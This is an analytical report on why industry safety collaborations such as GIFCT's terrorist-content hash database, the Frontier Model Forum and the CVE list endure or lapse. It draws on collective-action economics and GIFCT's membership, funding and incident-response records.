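# How one-off safety collaborations between technology companies become lasting institutions, or lapse

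## What counts as a lasting collaboration, and how to tell

Companies that compete to sell software, run social networks or build AI models sometimes agree to work together on safety, usually after a scandal, an attack or a demand from a government. Anyone who founds, joins or funds such an effort, and any official deciding whether to rely on it, has to judge whether it will still be doing its work in five or ten years. The record is mixed. The practice of reporting software flaws privately to the companies that make the software grew up after 1988 and is now routine. Four rivals announced a shared database of terrorist images in 2016, and the organisation that grew out of it has about forty members. Other joint promises lapsed without any announcement.

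In this report, a collaboration is any joint safety effort that competing companies join without being legally required to. It becomes an institution when its rules and work continue after its founders and first funder have left and the event that prompted it has passed. Most joint efforts on AI are too recent to judge by this demanding standard.

### Five forms

The lightest form is the pledge, a public promise that several companies sign with no organisation behind it. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls on their AI models, an independent auditor to check those controls, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump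 called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, so this pledge may yet acquire an organisation.

A shared resource is something that members build together and all use. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, keeps a database of perceptual hashes. These are short codes computed from an image or video that stay nearly the same when someone slightly alters the file. Members compare the hashes of new uploads with those in the database to find copies of known terrorist material without having to share the material itself. In 2024 the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025). Economists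 call such a resource a club good, because members can keep outsiders from using it.

A shared procedure needs no jointly held asset and sometimes no owner. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for example, whoever finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Companies and researchers follow this practice without having to join an organization.

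The Frontier Model Forum is a forum with staff. Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, set it up as a non-profit in 2023. Its board has one member each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hosts expert groups, publishes guidance on testing models, makes research grants and runs a channel for members to share information about threats. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

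The most binding form is the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can punish breaches, often under a government regulator. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an equivalent for AI. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write rules on how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who may work as an outside auditor. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) found that its enforcement powers were still undefined. Unless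 it can punish members, it will be a forum with staff rather than a self-regulatory organisation.

One organisation can combine several of these five forms. GIFCT is a forum with staff that maintains a shared resource, its database, and runs a common procedure, its Incident Response Framework, for alerting members when an attack has an online element. It is better to judge these parts separately, since either the database or the forum could outlast the other. The five forms are also not stages that every successful effort goes through. Vulnerability disclosure, for example, has lasted longer than any of the AI bodies without becoming a regulator.

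### What can become of a collaboration

Some collaborations persist informally, with the same people at the same companies doing the work and no legal body responsible for it. The terrorist-content database began this way. Others formalise, meaning they gain a legal identity, written rules, a budget and staff, or a place in law or a technical standard. GIFCT did this after the 2019 terrorist attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, and is now an independent non-profit.

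A government can also take over the work, either by writing the promise into law or by running the programme itself. The September 2026 accord left room for this: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

A dormant collaboration still exists on paper but produces little or nothing, while a lapsed one has stopped working, with or without an announcement. The two can look alike from outside for years, especially if they are pledges, which have no office to close or staff to dismiss.

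The remaining outcome is a handover to a successor. AI companies and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for outside research, and a non-profit called the Meridian Institute managed it. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients that November, so the manager's health was a poor guide to whether the fund would last.

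Few of these outcomes are final. The political scientist Julia Gray has studied the same problem in organisations that governments create. Her *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) sorts them into four states (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) and shows that they move between them. One of her cases is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which became today's OECD. Such change makes it harder to judge whether a collaboration has lasted, because an organisation can drop the work in its founding charter entirely and carry on with other mandates, as Gray had noted in earlier work. For a company that joined for the original purpose, or a foundation that paid for it, that counts as a lapse even if the organisation keeps its name.

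### Survival and effectiveness

An organisation can survive without changing anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the vitality of international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and classed nearly 38 per cent of them as "zombies", which endure without truly functioning. The category also applies to corporate collaborations, but the share may be quite different, because states founded the organisations Gray studied and a company can leave a forum more easily than a state can leave a treaty.

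One reason to expect zombie institutions among companies is that a firm under criticism benefits as soon as it joins a safety body, whether or not the body later does anything. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the plans for the new standards authority, cites a person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work. That person doubted that founding such organisations solves the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body.

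A collaboration can go quiet without having failed. Gray argues that a stagnant organisation that keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority, memory and means of coordination, and adapt when politics changes. An incident-response network should be idle most of the time. A collaboration can also close because it has succeeded. If a legislature turns a pledge into law, for example, the pledge becomes largely unnecessary.

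Showing that a collaboration is effective requires comparing the harm that occurs with it to the harm that would have occurred without it. For the terrorist-content database, one could compare how long copies of a known attack video stay up on members' sites and on similar non-members' sites. This would probably overstate the database's effect, because companies that join tend to have larger safety teams already. Annual reports mostly give counts of activity, which are much easier to collect.

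### Signs of life

The checklist below tests whether a collaboration is still active. Only two of its items, use by members and consequences for members, come close to testing whether it has any effect, and those two are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

| Sign | Where the public can look |
|---|---|
| Recent output | Dated publications, alerts and events, compared with the body's own earlier years |
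| Actual use by members | Adoption figures; counts of what members contributed, matched or acted on |
| Budget and number of payers | Annual reports; the tax filings of US non-profits |
| Permanent staff | Staff pages, job advertisements, headcounts in tax filings |
| Rules revised since founding | Dated bylaws and policies; outside reviews and the body's replies |
| Survival of a founder's exit | Successive lists of members and of the board |
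| Consequences for a member that ignores the rules | Published suspensions, expulsions or fines, with names |

Recent output is the easiest sign of a lasting collaboration to find and the easiest to fake. Both of the main forums, GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum, have plenty of it. GIFCT published its seventh yearly transparency report in May 2026, and its *News & Updates* page includes alerts from that summer, including one for an attack in Schongau, Germany. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists a paper on incident reporting, also from May 2026.

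Totals need to be read more carefully than dates. GIFCT's annual report for 2024 gives seven activations of the incident framework in its summary, but formal responses to four events in the board chair's letter a few pages later. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports 14 activations for 2025. GIFCT also rewrote the framework that year, so the doubling could reflect more attacks, a lower threshold for activation, or both.

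Use by members is a better sign of a lasting collaboration than output, but there is less published evidence of it. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that member firms had successfully shared information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It did not give the number of items shared, the number of firms that sent them, or an example of a safeguard that a firm changed as a result. The announcement could therefore describe anything from two firms trading one file each to a busy daily exchange.

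The size of a shared database has a similar weakness, because it measures what members have contributed over the years, not whether anyone checks uploads against it. Size also depends on what is counted. In 2022 GIFCT had 2.1 million hashes from about 370,000 distinct items, so mistaking hashes for items would have overstated the collection almost sixfold. The *Annual transparency report 2025* of the Tech Coalition, an alliance of companies against online child sexual exploitation, comes closer to measuring use, with sections on the adoption of image and video hashing. Prospective members and funders can ask for more than is published. A good first request would be for the number of firms that contributed in the last quarter and the number that only received, which would also expose free riding, or benefiting without contributing a fair share.

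The number of funders a collaboration has matters more than its total funding. The Frontier Model Forum's revenue rose from $2 million to $3 million between its 2024 and 2025 financial years, which is a healthy sign. But its annual report doesn't break revenue down by member, so an outsider can't tell whether the Forum would survive losing its largest payer. Tax filings help only partly, because they appear late and usually leave out contributors' names. Relying on a single payer is risky. CVE, the public list that gives each known software flaw a common number, nearly lost its US government contract in April 2025, after 25 years of use.

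Among the signs of a lasting collaboration, permanent staff has the strongest research support. In Gray's data on intergovernmental bodies, whether an organisation stayed active, merely endured or died correlated with its secretariat's ability to attract talented people and make policy on its own. Talented people may well avoid organisations that are already failing, but the correlation still suggests asking what the staff may decide without the members' approval, which can't be judged from a headcount. In 2025 GIFCT took a promising step by moving the job of advising membership applicants from an outside partner to its own employees. But permanent staff can also be a misleading sign, because employees have reason to keep a body going after its purpose has gone.

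Revised rules show that somebody still cares how the body works. GIFCT's board rewrote its bylaws in 2024, and members now elect up to two companies to the board each year. Discord and Twitch hold those seats for 2026, but the three remaining founders outnumber them and keep their seats without election. *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), an essay on international organisations, cautions that new members and amended charters are poor measures of what happens inside a body. Revisions that answer outside criticism deserve more weight. GIFCT's *2025: A Year In Review* (2025) acknowledges that it expanded the board following a recommendation in a human rights assessment. An academic consortium on terrorism also helped draft recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate.

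A founder's exit is the closest thing to a natural experiment for testing whether a collaboration will last. GIFCT began with four founding companies, but its *Governance* page now names only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, not X (formerly Twitter). GIFCT still grew, from 33 members at the end of 2024 to 39 in its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025). Membership totals can hide departures, though. GIFCT announced seven new members in 2025, which should have brought the total to 40, so at least one company had probably left, but the year-end review doesn't mention it. A list of board members also won't show whether a founder has kept its seat but withdrawn its engineers and money.

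The last sign is whether a body punishes members that break its rules. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and it publishes its decisions. The AI bodies have nothing comparable so far. The Frontier Model Forum requires a record of safety from firms that want to join, but an entry requirement does not necessarily bind a firm after it joins. Enforcement can also be hard to identify from outside. In 2024 the Khaleej Times relayed a report in *The Sunday Times* that GIFCT members thought X's place on the board undermined the group's credibility. X's name later disappeared from the board, but an outsider cannot tell from the lists alone whether the company left by choice or was removed by its peers, which is the only case that would count as enforcement. If a body has never punished anyone, its members may have followed the rules, or it may be unwilling to enforce them.

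### Timeline

- **November 1988:** After the Morris worm disables thousands of computers, the US defence research agency DARPA funds an emergency response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University.
- **September 1999:** MITRE, a US non-profit, launches the CVE list of software flaws.
- **September 2016:** Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- **December 2016:** Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announce a shared database of terrorist-content hashes.
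- **June 2017:** The same four companies found GIFCT.
- **September 2019:** GIFCT's founders announce that it will become an independent organisation.
- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and four of them found the Frontier Model Forum.
- **February 2024:** Twenty technology companies sign an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.
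- **May 2024:** Sixteen AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **March 2025:** Members of the Frontier Model Forum sign an information-sharing agreement.
- **April 2025:** The US government extends MITRE's contract for CVE just as it is about to expire.
- **June 2025:** The Meridian Institute announces its closure, and the AI Safety Fund passes to the Frontier Model Forum.
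- **September 2026:** Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, and six companies sign the White House accord.

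## Working out whether rivals gain by staying

A member that can get the same benefits from outside a collaboration has no reason to keep contributing to it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, and a little algebra is enough to identify which features of an agreement give companies a reason to stay.

### Free riding, and how small groups escape it

Suppose four companies want a shared list of known attack methods. All four would be safer with it, but each would prefer the other three to do the work. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) showed that this preference can stop a group from acting even when its members agree completely about the goal. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and the member benefits from the result whether or not it contributes. Rational members therefore contribute nothing unless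 somebody compels them or offers a separate reward that only contributors receive. Olson called such rewards and penalties selective incentives.

Small groups can do better, because one member may gain enough to pay the whole cost. Olson's condition is that F > C/V, where F is that member's share of the benefit, C is the cost of the good and V is its value to the whole group. If a list costs 10 and is worth 30 to the four companies together, a company needs more than a third of the benefit to have reason to build it alone. If the largest gets half, it gains 15 for a cost of 10. Olson called a group with such a member privileged. If the companies benefit equally, each gains 7.5 and none will pay alone, although all would profit from splitting the cost. Olson called this an intermediate group. Its members are few enough to notice when one of them stops paying, but Olson thought that theory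 could not settle whether they would cooperate.

Even a privileged group gets less than it needs. The largest company stops adding to the list once the next entry is no longer worth its cost to that company alone, although the others would still benefit. The others use what it provides and add little, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large company can't easily threaten to stop, because it would lose the most. A founder that pays for most of a shared database should therefore expect the others to contribute little and the database to be smaller than the members' common interest requires. Olson's remedy was to split the cost of each addition in proportion to the benefits, but that is hard to arrange because each company has a reason to understate how much it benefits.

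Olson also explained how companies can be rivals in one matter and partners in another. Companies in a market want fewer competitors because they compete for the same sales. But they welcome newcomers when pursuing a benefit that one company can enjoy without taking it from the rest, such as a lower tax. A shared list of attack methods resembles the lower tax. An agreement to delay risky products is closer to a price cartel, because a company that stays out can take customers from those that wait. Almost every competitor therefore has to join, which lets each hold out for better terms. So a founder can start information sharing with whichever companies are willing, but joint restraint needs nearly all the serious competitors from the start.

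### When repetition makes contributing worthwhile

An intermediate group has a better chance if its members deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that n companies each decide in every period whether to contribute. Contributing costs a company c and gives every company, including the contributor, a benefit of b. Assume that c is larger than b, so no company would contribute for its own benefit alone, but smaller than nb, so the group gains from every contribution.

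If all contribute, each company gains nb − c per period. A company that stops while the others continue avoids c and gains (n − 1)b in that period, which is more. We assume the others then stop for good, so the defector gains nothing afterwards.

The choice depends on how much a company cares about the future. Let w be the weight that it puts on the next period, so that with w = 0.9 a gain of 1 next period counts as 0.9 today. Contributing for ever is then worth (nb − c)(1 + w + w² + …), which equals (nb − c)/(1 − w). This is at least as good as stopping when

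(nb − c) / (1 − w) ≥ (n − 1)b

which rearranges to

w ≥ (c − b) / ((n − 1)b).

The top of the fraction is what a company saves by skipping one contribution, and the bottom is what it loses in the next period when the others stop contributing.

Suppose four companies can each contribute at a cost of 5 per period, and each contribution is worth 1.5 to every company. If all contribute, each gains 4 × 1.5 − 5 = 1 per period, while a defector gets 4.5 once. The required weight is 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. At a weight of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and stopping 4.5, so the companies stay. If there is also a 20 per cent chance in each period that the project ends for some unrelated reason, such as a funder's withdrawal, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Staying is then worth only about 3.6, and every company does better to stop, even though the work and its costs haven't changed. Doubt about whether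 a collaboration will last can therefore be enough to end it, which is a good reason to commit money for several years at the start.

Frequent exchanges help too. A company that gives next quarter a weight of 0.9 gives next year a weight of only about 0.66, so the same four companies could keep up a quarterly exchange but fail at a yearly one.

A stronger remedy is to let only contributors use the result, which makes it a club good. A company that stops contributing then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by staying. As long as the other three contribute, a company does better by staying even if it gives no weight to the future. Entry conditions alone, like GIFCT's, don't have this effect.

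Going first is still risky with exclusion, because a company that contributes while the other three hold back loses 3.5. If it expects the others either all to contribute or all to hold back, it needs to be at least 78 per cent confident that they will contribute for contributing to be worthwhile, the same fraction as before. Losing a member is also dangerous, since the remaining three companies would each receive 4.5 for a cost of 5 and would do better to quit. Exclusion works only for information that goes out of date, because a company that leaves can keep what it has already received. It also reduces safety, since terrorist videos and software flaws do harm on non-members' systems too.

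Real collaborations differ from the example in other ways:

- **Unequal companies.** A company that values each contribution at 6 will pay 5 whatever the others do, so a collaboration can survive with one committed giant and several free riders.
- **Hidden defection.** A company can send in trivial reports and keep the serious ones back. If the others take three periods to notice, the defector collects 4.5 three times and the required weight rises to 0.92.
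- **Legal risk.** An extra 0.5 per period for lawyers and possible liability raises the required weight to 0.89.
- **Group size.** The formula makes cooperation easier in larger groups, because a defector has more to lose. This seems to contradict Olson, but the formula assumes that everyone notices a defector and that organising forty companies costs no more per member than organising four.

Outside pressure is also missing from the formula, and it can change the result.

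### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Groups often cooperate more than such calculations predict. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reported that letting people talk to each other reduced their overuse of a shared resource and raised their joint payoffs, contrary to game theory's predictions. She drew eight design principles from long-lived arrangements for managing resources such as forests and irrigation water. Some of these principles suit a handful of large technology companies much better than others do.

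| Principle | Fit with a few large rivals |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around who may use the resource | Good: a short membership list is easy to draw up |
| Rules that match local conditions | Partial: a cloud provider and a social network see different threats, so equal quotas would measure effort badly |
| Users have a say in changing the rules | Good: every company can have a seat, though founders may use theirs to block change |
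| Monitors who answer to the users | Poor: the evidence lies inside companies that keep secrets from each other |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | Partial: members can limit a company's access before expelling it, but may not dare to punish the one that pays most |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Good: few people need to agree |
| Governments accept the users' right to organise | Uncertain: competition law limits what rivals may agree on |
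| Smaller groups within larger ones | Good for a body that covers several risks, unnecessary for four companies with one database |

Monitoring is the most serious mismatch. In *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the monitors are the users themselves or are at least partly accountable to them. A farmer can often see whether a neighbour is taking water out of turn, but an AI company can't see which threats a rival has discovered and kept quiet about. The members therefore need staff or an outside auditor whom they all trust with their secrets.

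The resources also differ, because water runs out when somebody takes too much, whereas a thousand companies can use the same warning about an attack. The danger for a safety collaboration is that members contribute too little, so its rules should focus on contributions. Farmers also depend on their irrigation system for a living and can't easily move, while a large company can usually leave a safety forum and carry on with its business.

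### Whether sharing security information pays

Sharing security information is close to the four-company example. Since 1998 the US government has encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where competing companies can warn each other of attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies in such a centre. Each company chooses how much to spend on security, and some of that spending also protects the other if the two share what they learn.

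Both companies gain when somebody enforces information sharing. In one numerical example, companies that would have spent 10 and 8 without sharing get the same protection for about 7 and 6. Sharing always lowers the total cost, but it doesn't always improve security, because a company may cut its own spending by more than the shared information makes up for.

In Gordon and colleagues' model, if each company can choose how much security information to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. A company that receives more information spends less on its own security and therefore has less to send back, so a company that shares more gets less in return. This happens even though the model leaves out any wish to see the other company suffer. The paper proposed charging each company for the losses the other actually suffers, and paying it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected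 if both behaved ideally. Each would then treat the other's losses as its own. Somebody would have to verify the losses, which companies worried about their reputation would rather hide. The paper also cited a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it told an ISAC.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Buyers trust a company more when they know it is working with a competitor to prevent breaches, and sharing by one company leads the other to share and invest more. The gains are greater for larger companies and for those whose products are close substitutes, which fairly describes the leading AI developers. A company that commits first also leads its rival to share more than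 if both chose at once, so it may be worth persuading one large company to commit publicly before approaching the rest. However, some of the gain comes from weaker price competition, and Gal-Or and Ghose wanted the law to allow coordination on security but forbid it on prices.

The hopeful result disappears if customers don't reward the sharing. It also weakens if security costs grow with sales, because shared knowledge then lowers a rival's cost per sale and lets it cut prices. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore depends on whether customers notice the sharing. A bank choosing a software supplier may notice that it advertises its membership of an ISAC, but customers can hardly reward confidential exchanges like those of the Frontier Model Forum. Neither paper models repeated interaction between the companies, so both leave out the threat that sustains cooperation in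 the four-company example.

Some obstacles to sharing are more ordinary. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists fear of breaking privacy or antitrust law, reluctance to help competitors, and worry that news of an attack will hurt sales or the share price. For these reasons, a company can believe that sharing is good for the industry and still keep its own incidents secret.

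### Cooperation between AI developers

AI developers could share warnings, but they could also agree to test their systems for longer or release them later. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, named five factors that make such cooperation more likely. Each has a counterpart in the four-company example with open access:

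- **High trust:** the company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all gain a lot if all cooperate (the 1 per period).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses little (the loss of 3.5).
- **Low advantage:** a company that defects alone gains little (the 4.5).
- **Shared downside:** all do badly if all defect (the 0 after cooperation ends).

Several features of AI development worsen these numbers. When the leading companies are nearly level, each gains more by cutting corners. Very rapid progress makes their dealings more like a single round than a repeated game. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly, so the others don't know when to respond. But Askell and colleagues pointed out that arriving second can be better than arriving first, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and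 mistakes. They also saw value in some forgiveness, because a misunderstanding can otherwise start a cycle of distrust. The rule in the four-company example, under which one lapse ends the collaboration, is harsher than most groups should adopt.

Later writers have been more pessimistic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that repetition sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, the game never ends and everyone can see what the others do, and that AI development does not meet these conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an "existential race to capture market share" that distorts how AI companies invest in research. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance, but the concern about a race doesn't depend on whether insurance is the right remedy. In the four-company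 example, at a weight of 0.9, staying is worth 10 and stopping 4.5. If stopping also gave a company a market lead worth more than 5.5, the company would stop.

Dasdan's conditions are stricter than cooperation requires. Companies can cooperate in a game that ends, provided that none of them knows which round will be the last. Slow detection means they must place more weight on future gains, but it does not make cooperation impossible. The pessimists' case is strong for agreements to slow down, where a defector may win customers permanently. It is much weaker for sharing reports of attacks, which requires less sacrifice and rarely gives anyone a decisive lead. The members of the Frontier Model Forum chose this easier form of cooperation when they signed their information-sharing agreement in 2025, so its success would be little evidence of whether they could also delay a product together.

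### Shared reputation and the threat of regulation

Companies may also stay because they fear that, if the collaboration failed, a rival's accident would hurt them too. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979, would damage the whole industry's reputation. This gives each company an interest in its competitors' safety. But the industry's reputation is a collective good of Olson's kind, since a careless company bears only part of the damage it does. Fear of a shared scandal therefore gives a company only a weak reason to spend more on its own safety.

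The threat of regulation works in a similar way. Askell and colleagues list burdensome regulation among the consequences of releasing unsafe products. They note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid it, and that this has worked better in nuclear power, where a government regulator can impose sanctions, than in chemicals.

A modest threat of regulation can be enough to sustain cooperation. In the earlier example, the four companies' weight on the next period had fallen to 0.72, too low for cooperation. If new laws would cost each company 5 per period, and the collapse of their project would make such laws 10 percentage points more likely in every later period, a defector expects to lose 0.5 per period after the collapse. This lowers the required weight from 0.78 to 0.70, so all four stay. If legislators lose interest and the increase in likelihood shrinks to 5 points, the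 required weight rises to about 0.74 and cooperation fails again.

Both pressures probably weaken as attention fades. A threat from a legislature that has turned to other matters is hard to believe, and customers who have forgotten a scandal go back to judging companies one by one. A company may then gain more by presenting itself as safer than its rivals than by protecting the industry's name. Regulation is also a weaker threat because, as Askell and colleagues observe, AI companies can generally relocate to another country, and some companies want regulation. Microsoft asked for rules on facial recognition because companies might not recover the cost of safeguards they built voluntarily.

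GIFCT's founders announced its independence in the same year as the Christchurch attacks, when governments and the public were still watching. Founders of other collaborations should use such periods of scrutiny to secure terms that will keep members from leaving once the pressure has gone. The most important are funding commitments that last several years and a rule that companies lose access when they stop contributing.

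## Building a shared database of terrorist content

GIFCT's database is a well-documented case of rival technology companies building and maintaining a safety resource together. A company can share a hash with little effort and without giving away anything a competitor could sell. Harder questions arose later about who decides what goes into the database and how an outsider could find a mistake.

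### How a match works

Suppose a moderator at one company finds a video of a killing that an armed group has published. The company's software computes a perceptual hash of the video, the moderator adds a label such as "graphic violence", and the company uploads both to the database. It doesn't share the video itself or any information about who posted it. When somebody uploads a copy to a second company's site, that company's software hashes the file and looks for a close match. In the process that GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes, the second company then passes the file to a human reviewer and acts under its own rules. It doesn't have to remove a file because of a match, and may leave the clip up if, for example, a news channel posted it.

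An ordinary file hash would be no use for this, because changing one pixel gives a completely different code. A toy example shows how a perceptual hash tolerates small changes. Shrink an image to a grid of 4 × 4 squares, then write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each that is darker. This gives a hash of 16 bits. To compare two images, count the positions where their hashes differ, and call them a match if the count does not exceed a threshold, here 3. The hash in the database is 1100 1100 0011 0010, and three people upload images:

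| Upload | Hash | Differing bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same image with a small logo added | 1100 1101 0111 0000 | 3 | Correct match |
| An unrelated photograph of a beach | 1110 1100 0011 0110 | 2 | False match |
| The same image, cropped | 0000 1110 0111 0011 | 5 | Miss |

No threshold classifies all three images correctly, because the beach image happens to be closer to the original than either copy is. Raising the threshold to 5 would catch the cropped copy, but it would also raise the chance that an unrelated image matches from about 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent, if every 16-bit code were equally likely.

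Real systems use longer hashes, which separate copies from unrelated images much better. PDQ, an image-hashing method that Facebook released in 2019, produces 256 bits. Its documentation suggests treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in at most 31 bits, whereas the hashes of unrelated images typically differ in about 128. This makes false matches rare. However, people who want to spread a video look for edits that push it past the threshold, such as mirroring it or filming it off a screen. Members can hash the altered copies too, which helps explain why the database holds about six hashes for every distinct item.

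Better hashing can't solve the problem of context. A recruiter and a human rights group documenting a war crime may post the same clip, and the two files will have the same hash. The software correctly reports a match in both cases, but a company that removes both posts has made a mistake.

### From child abuse images to terrorism

The method comes from efforts to stop the spread of child abuse images. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA. It converts a picture to greyscale at a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. Microsoft donated the tool to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the non-profit to which US law requires companies to report such images. Other companies then began checking uploads against lists of known images. Possessing these images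 is a crime almost everywhere, whatever the purpose. A body outside the industry could keep a list of them.

Terrorist content had neither advantage, because its meaning depends on who posts it and why, and governments disagree about which groups are terrorists. Companies were still under strong pressure to act. GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech* traces the organisation's origins to between 2014 and 2017, when Islamist extremists were publishing propaganda on an unprecedented scale and spreading it across many sites. In 2016 Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, offered companies a hashing tool for extremist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube instead announced their own database that December.

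At first, the database covered only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. Using an existing list meant that four competing companies didn't have to agree on a definition of terrorism, but it also excluded content from attackers with no tie to those groups.

The same companies founded GIFCT in June 2017, giving the arrangement a name and a wider programme. The founding statement, in GIFCT's *About Our Leadership*, promised cooperation with smaller companies, academics, civil society and governments. The forum still had no independent staff, and it grew slowly. Dropbox, Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined in 2019, but LinkedIn and WhatsApp already belonged to two founding members, Microsoft and Facebook.

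### What changed after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked at upload, so about 300,000 were posted before it removed them. Facebook also added hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions to the shared database. The gunman was a white supremacist, so his video fell outside the UN list, and GIFCT had to create a separate label for it on the day of the attack.

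The companies then widened the database to include attackers' footage of their own violence. They also wrote a Content Incident Protocol, which set out how to alert each other and share hashes during an attack. They first used it in October 2019, after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. By then, New Zealand and France had launched the Christchurch Call, a joint pledge by governments and technology companies, and GIFCT's founders had announced in September that it would become independent.

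GIFCT began work as a separate non-profit in 2020, with its own staff, an operating board of founding companies that makes the decisions, and a committee that advises it. Governments and intergovernmental bodies may hold only a minority of the committee's seats, and its chair must come from outside government. The first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, returned to government in 2022. GIFCT carried on under an interim director, Erin Saltman, until it appointed Naureen Chowdhury Fink (GIFCT, 2022). A body that depended on one person's contacts might not have been able to continue after that person left.

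Companies that want to join must now meet six criteria:

- a public ban on terrorist or violent extremist activity
- a way to handle users' reports and appeals
- a willingness to explore technical tools
- regular transparency reports
- a public commitment to human rights
- support for civil society groups that oppose extremism

These criteria give GIFCT some influence over companies that want to join. In 2025 its advice to members and applicants led six companies to make a human rights commitment and three to publish their first transparency report. But the criteria don't require companies to contribute hashes, and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database without adding to it. The database is a club good because only those members can use it.

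GIFCT replaced the original protocol in September 2025. Its framework now has three types of response. A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker has produced footage, and it is the only type that opens the database to hashes from the attack. A Digital Footprint Incident covers an attacker who has a large online presence but made no footage. An Incident Advisory covers events whose facts are still unclear. The operating board must formally decide to open the database, which makes it clearly responsible for that decision.

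Even a fast response by GIFCT covers only its member companies. In May 2022 a gunman broadcast his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch, which said it ended the stream within two minutes. GIFCT activated its protocol the same day. But a copy reached Streamable, a video site that was not a member, where it was viewed more than three million times, according to press reports. Streamable joined GIFCT in 2024. Founders of similar databases should recruit small hosting sites early, because people whose videos are blocked by the large sites will turn to the small ones next.

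### What the annual reports count

GIFCT's reports for 2024 and 2025 give the following figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at year end | 33 | 39 |
| Hashes in the database | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Hashes with feedback from members | about 2% | about 2% |
| Incident activations | 7 | 14 |
| Activations that opened hash sharing | 4 | 2 |
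| Contributions received | $3,207,500 | $3,760,921 |
| Spending | $3,305,731 | $3,239,223 |
| Spending on the database and incident response | $183,753 | $215,588 |

Membership has kept growing, and GIFCT (2026) counted 44 companies at its annual forum in November 2026. Fewer use the database. For 2025, GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use it or are connecting to it, counting Facebook, Instagram and Meta separately, so many of its 39 members do not check uploads against the database. None of that year's seven new members, which include TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic, is on the list. Some may have joined for the incident alerts or the research, and GIFCT says that the companies connected to the database mainly handle material that users upload.

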